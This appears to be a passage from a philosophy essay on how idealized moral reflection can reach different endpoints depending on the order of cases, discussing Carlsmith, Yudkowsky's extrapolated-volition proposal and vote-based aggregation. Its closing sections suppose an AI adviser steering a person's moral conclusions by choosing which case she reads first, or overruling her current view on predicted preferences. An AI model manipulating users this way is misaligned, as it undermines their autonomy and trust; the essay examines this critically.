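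Suppose Ruth does this with her three incompatible claims: that Switch is permissible, that Push is wrong, and that there is no moral difference between them. If she never reopens a decision, she reaches three endpoints, each rejecting a different claim. If she then combines the endpoints by majority vote on each claim, every claim passes two to one, so she accepts all three and returns to the contradiction she started with.

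She could avoid this by holding a vote on only two of the claims and working out the third from the results. The outcome then depends on which two she picks:

| Claims the endpoints vote on | Result of the vote | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Switch is permissible; Push is wrong | Both accepted | There is a moral difference, so she may divert but may not push |
| Switch is permissible; there is no moral difference | Both accepted | She may do either |
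| Push is wrong; there is no moral difference | Both accepted | She may do neither |

The three ways of voting lead to the same three endpoints as the original orders. Ruth must now decide which claims to vote on instead of which claim to consider first. This is a single-person version of the problem List found in groups whose members are all consistent.

Excluding unsuitable orders is not neutral either. If Ruth must judge each case before deciding whether the two differ, she always considers "no moral difference" last and always rejects it. A requirement that seems to concern only good procedure would therefore settle the dispute in favor of a moral difference.

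A 2013 online essay co-written by crazy88 suggests a parliament of many simulated versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths, who vote and trade with one another. Trading could help if the versions cared about different things. For example, a version that cared mainly about Push could give way on another question in return for support on Push. A comment on the essay adds that Yudkowsky's original proposal already involved evaluating a spread of possibilities, so including many versions is only a matter of computing power.

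However much computing power is available, someone still has to choose the parliament's members and voting rules. The essay acknowledges that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could produce a parliament dominated by the mad. Carlsmith compares asking for the best voting rules to telling a divided group to use the best procedure to vote on its voting procedure. Someone also has to decide when to combine views. *CEV* argues for finding what humanity coherently wants first and extrapolating afterwards, because views become harder to reconcile the further one extrapolates them.

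Ruth could average her confidence over the endpoints instead of voting. She would then be two-thirds confident in each claim, which is consistent. Averaging makes sense if there is a fact about Push for her to discover. If her endpoint is supposed to create that fact, it is unclear what her remaining doubt is about.

### If the truth doesn't depend on reflection

Someone who believes that moral truths exist independently of anyone's reflection can say that when endpoints disagree about Push, at most one of them is right, just as at most one of two disagreeing watches shows the correct time. On this view, the experiments bear on how well people can know moral truths but don't affect what those truths are.

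Anyone who uses reflection as evidence can give this reply. Firth, Brandt and Smith can't give it without abandoning their theories, because they define what is right, good or reasonable by how idealized people would respond. According to the 2013 essay on ideal advisers, Yudkowsky's proposal is in a better position because it treats extrapolation as a way for an AI to learn roughly what people value, so the result can be useful without being exact.

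Moral truth is also harder to know if it is independent of reflection. If Ruth follows one of the six orders at random, and each of the three endpoints is equally likely, she has at most a one-in-three chance of reaching the truth. She would need a reason to trust her own route that people on the other routes couldn't offer for theirs. Agreement wouldn't prove that an endpoint is correct either. Carlsmith imagines a wrong idea that captures everyone who reflects for long enough, which could happen if moral truth is independent of reflection.

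Still, someone who believes in independent moral truths has a good answer to Enoch's question of why we should idealize. Idealizing makes her judgments more likely to be accurate, just as charging her watch makes it more likely to show the right time. She also has a clear reason to consider the cases in several orders, since comparing the results could expose errors she would miss with only one.

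### Can Ruth accept more than one endpoint?

Scanlon was willing to say that two people with conflicting views could be equally justified. Perhaps the same is true of two endpoints that one person could reach. Carlsmith points out that many useful concepts are vague. For example, some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how little hair that takes. A comment in *Against utilitarianism* proposes that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others a different one, the two lives may be incomparable.

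This works well when Ruth is choosing between becoming a surgeon and becoming a cellist, because she can choose either without thinking the other would have been wrong. Push is more difficult because, according to one endpoint, shoving the man is wrong rather than one acceptable option among others. If Ruth reasons that both endpoints are acceptable, and that she may therefore push him, she has sided with the endpoint that permits it.

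She might instead accept only what all three endpoints share and treat the rest as unsettled. All three imply that if she may push, she may also divert. But they differ on whether she may do either, which is what she needs to know at the switch.

Carlsmith thinks Ruth has to choose. He treats idealized selves as advisers she can consult, and believes that at some point she creates her values instead of discovering them. This view doesn't need a single endpoint, but it weakens one attraction of idealizing, that it explains how people can be mistaken about what to value. Ruth could still make factual mistakes and fail to get what she wants, but it is less clear how her basic choice could be mistaken, or what would stop it from being arbitrary. Carlsmith is moderately optimistic about finding an answer but says he hasn't worked one out.

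### How many endpoints, and how far apart?

A person's idealized reflection could have many endpoints that hardly differ. Suppose it would settle 90 of 100 yes-or-no moral questions and leave the other ten open, with any combination of answers to those ten possible. There would then be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, endpoints, but any two would agree on at least 90 questions. A person whose reflection had only two endpoints, which disagreed on 60 of the questions, would have a much bigger problem.

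Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. If nearly all of them would reject such a life, he can treat it as a mistake without knowing which of them has the most authority. Similarly, Ruth may condemn cruelty and killing for fun at every endpoint, and reach different judgments only on cases like Push. Brandt could then say that some desires are irrational for her under every reasonable way of informing her, and an AI of the kind Yudkowsky imagined could act on the judgments that her endpoints share.

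The experiments give this reply some support, since nearly everyone agrees, when asked clearly, that a death counts against an action. But most of the experiments used disputed cases, so they can't show how large the shared core is. In Freivogel's simulations, the method alone didn't guarantee any verdict, which suggests that a core would have to come from people's starting convictions. Real people don't start from random convictions, though, and Ruth is unlikely to start out approving of cruelty.

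Counting the questions on which two endpoints differ can also be misleading, because some questions matter much more than others. Two people whose endpoints differ only on whether to push a man off a footbridge would live almost identical lives, but if they differed only on how much animals matter, they could eat differently every day, and could support different laws that would pass if enough people shared their views. For a powerful AI, a single disagreement about what kind of world to create, such as Carlsmith's choice between mirrors and puppies, could outweigh agreement on everything else.

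Yudkowsky proposed being more cautious about causing things than about preventing them. He thought that if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Such a rule limits the damage from a wrong guess about where reflection would end, without requiring the endpoints to agree.

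### Who chooses the order?

If a person could reach several endpoints, whoever arranges the cases and arguments may be able to influence which one she reaches without telling her anything false. Teachers and textbook writers already have some of this power. Yudkowsky recognized that the builders of a powerful AI would have much more. He argued that they deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but conceded that they would have to choose the first definition of what people would want. The AI could then use that definition to find a better one, and he was unsure whether different starting definitions would lead to the same result.

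An AI adviser could have a similar influence on one person at a time. Carlsmith discusses a test for illegitimate influence, which is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. A chatbot that can move similar people toward either of two opposing candidates comes close to failing this test. But the test has exceptions in both directions. People would have become attached to different hometowns and families if they had grown up elsewhere, yet few of them regard this as manipulation. And an altruist could object to the egoist novel even if it worked only because of what it says.

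Shemmer argues that a fully informed self should give only advice that it could, at least in principle, justify to someone the person has good reason to trust, which suggests that the adviser's reasons matter. An AI that showed Ruth Push first to make her condemn Switch could hardly justify its choice to her by giving that reason. It might be able to justify the same order if it chose it because Push raises a consideration she would otherwise miss, provided it also told her how people tend to respond when they read Switch first.

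Shuffling the cases would stop the adviser from choosing their order, but Ruth would still read one before the other. Yudkowsky's rule for ordinary friendships offers some protection. He thought people should not act on what a friend would supposedly want after further reflection if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. An adviser that followed this rule could influence what Ruth thinks about next, but it could not overrule her current view based on a prediction of what she would eventually conclude.
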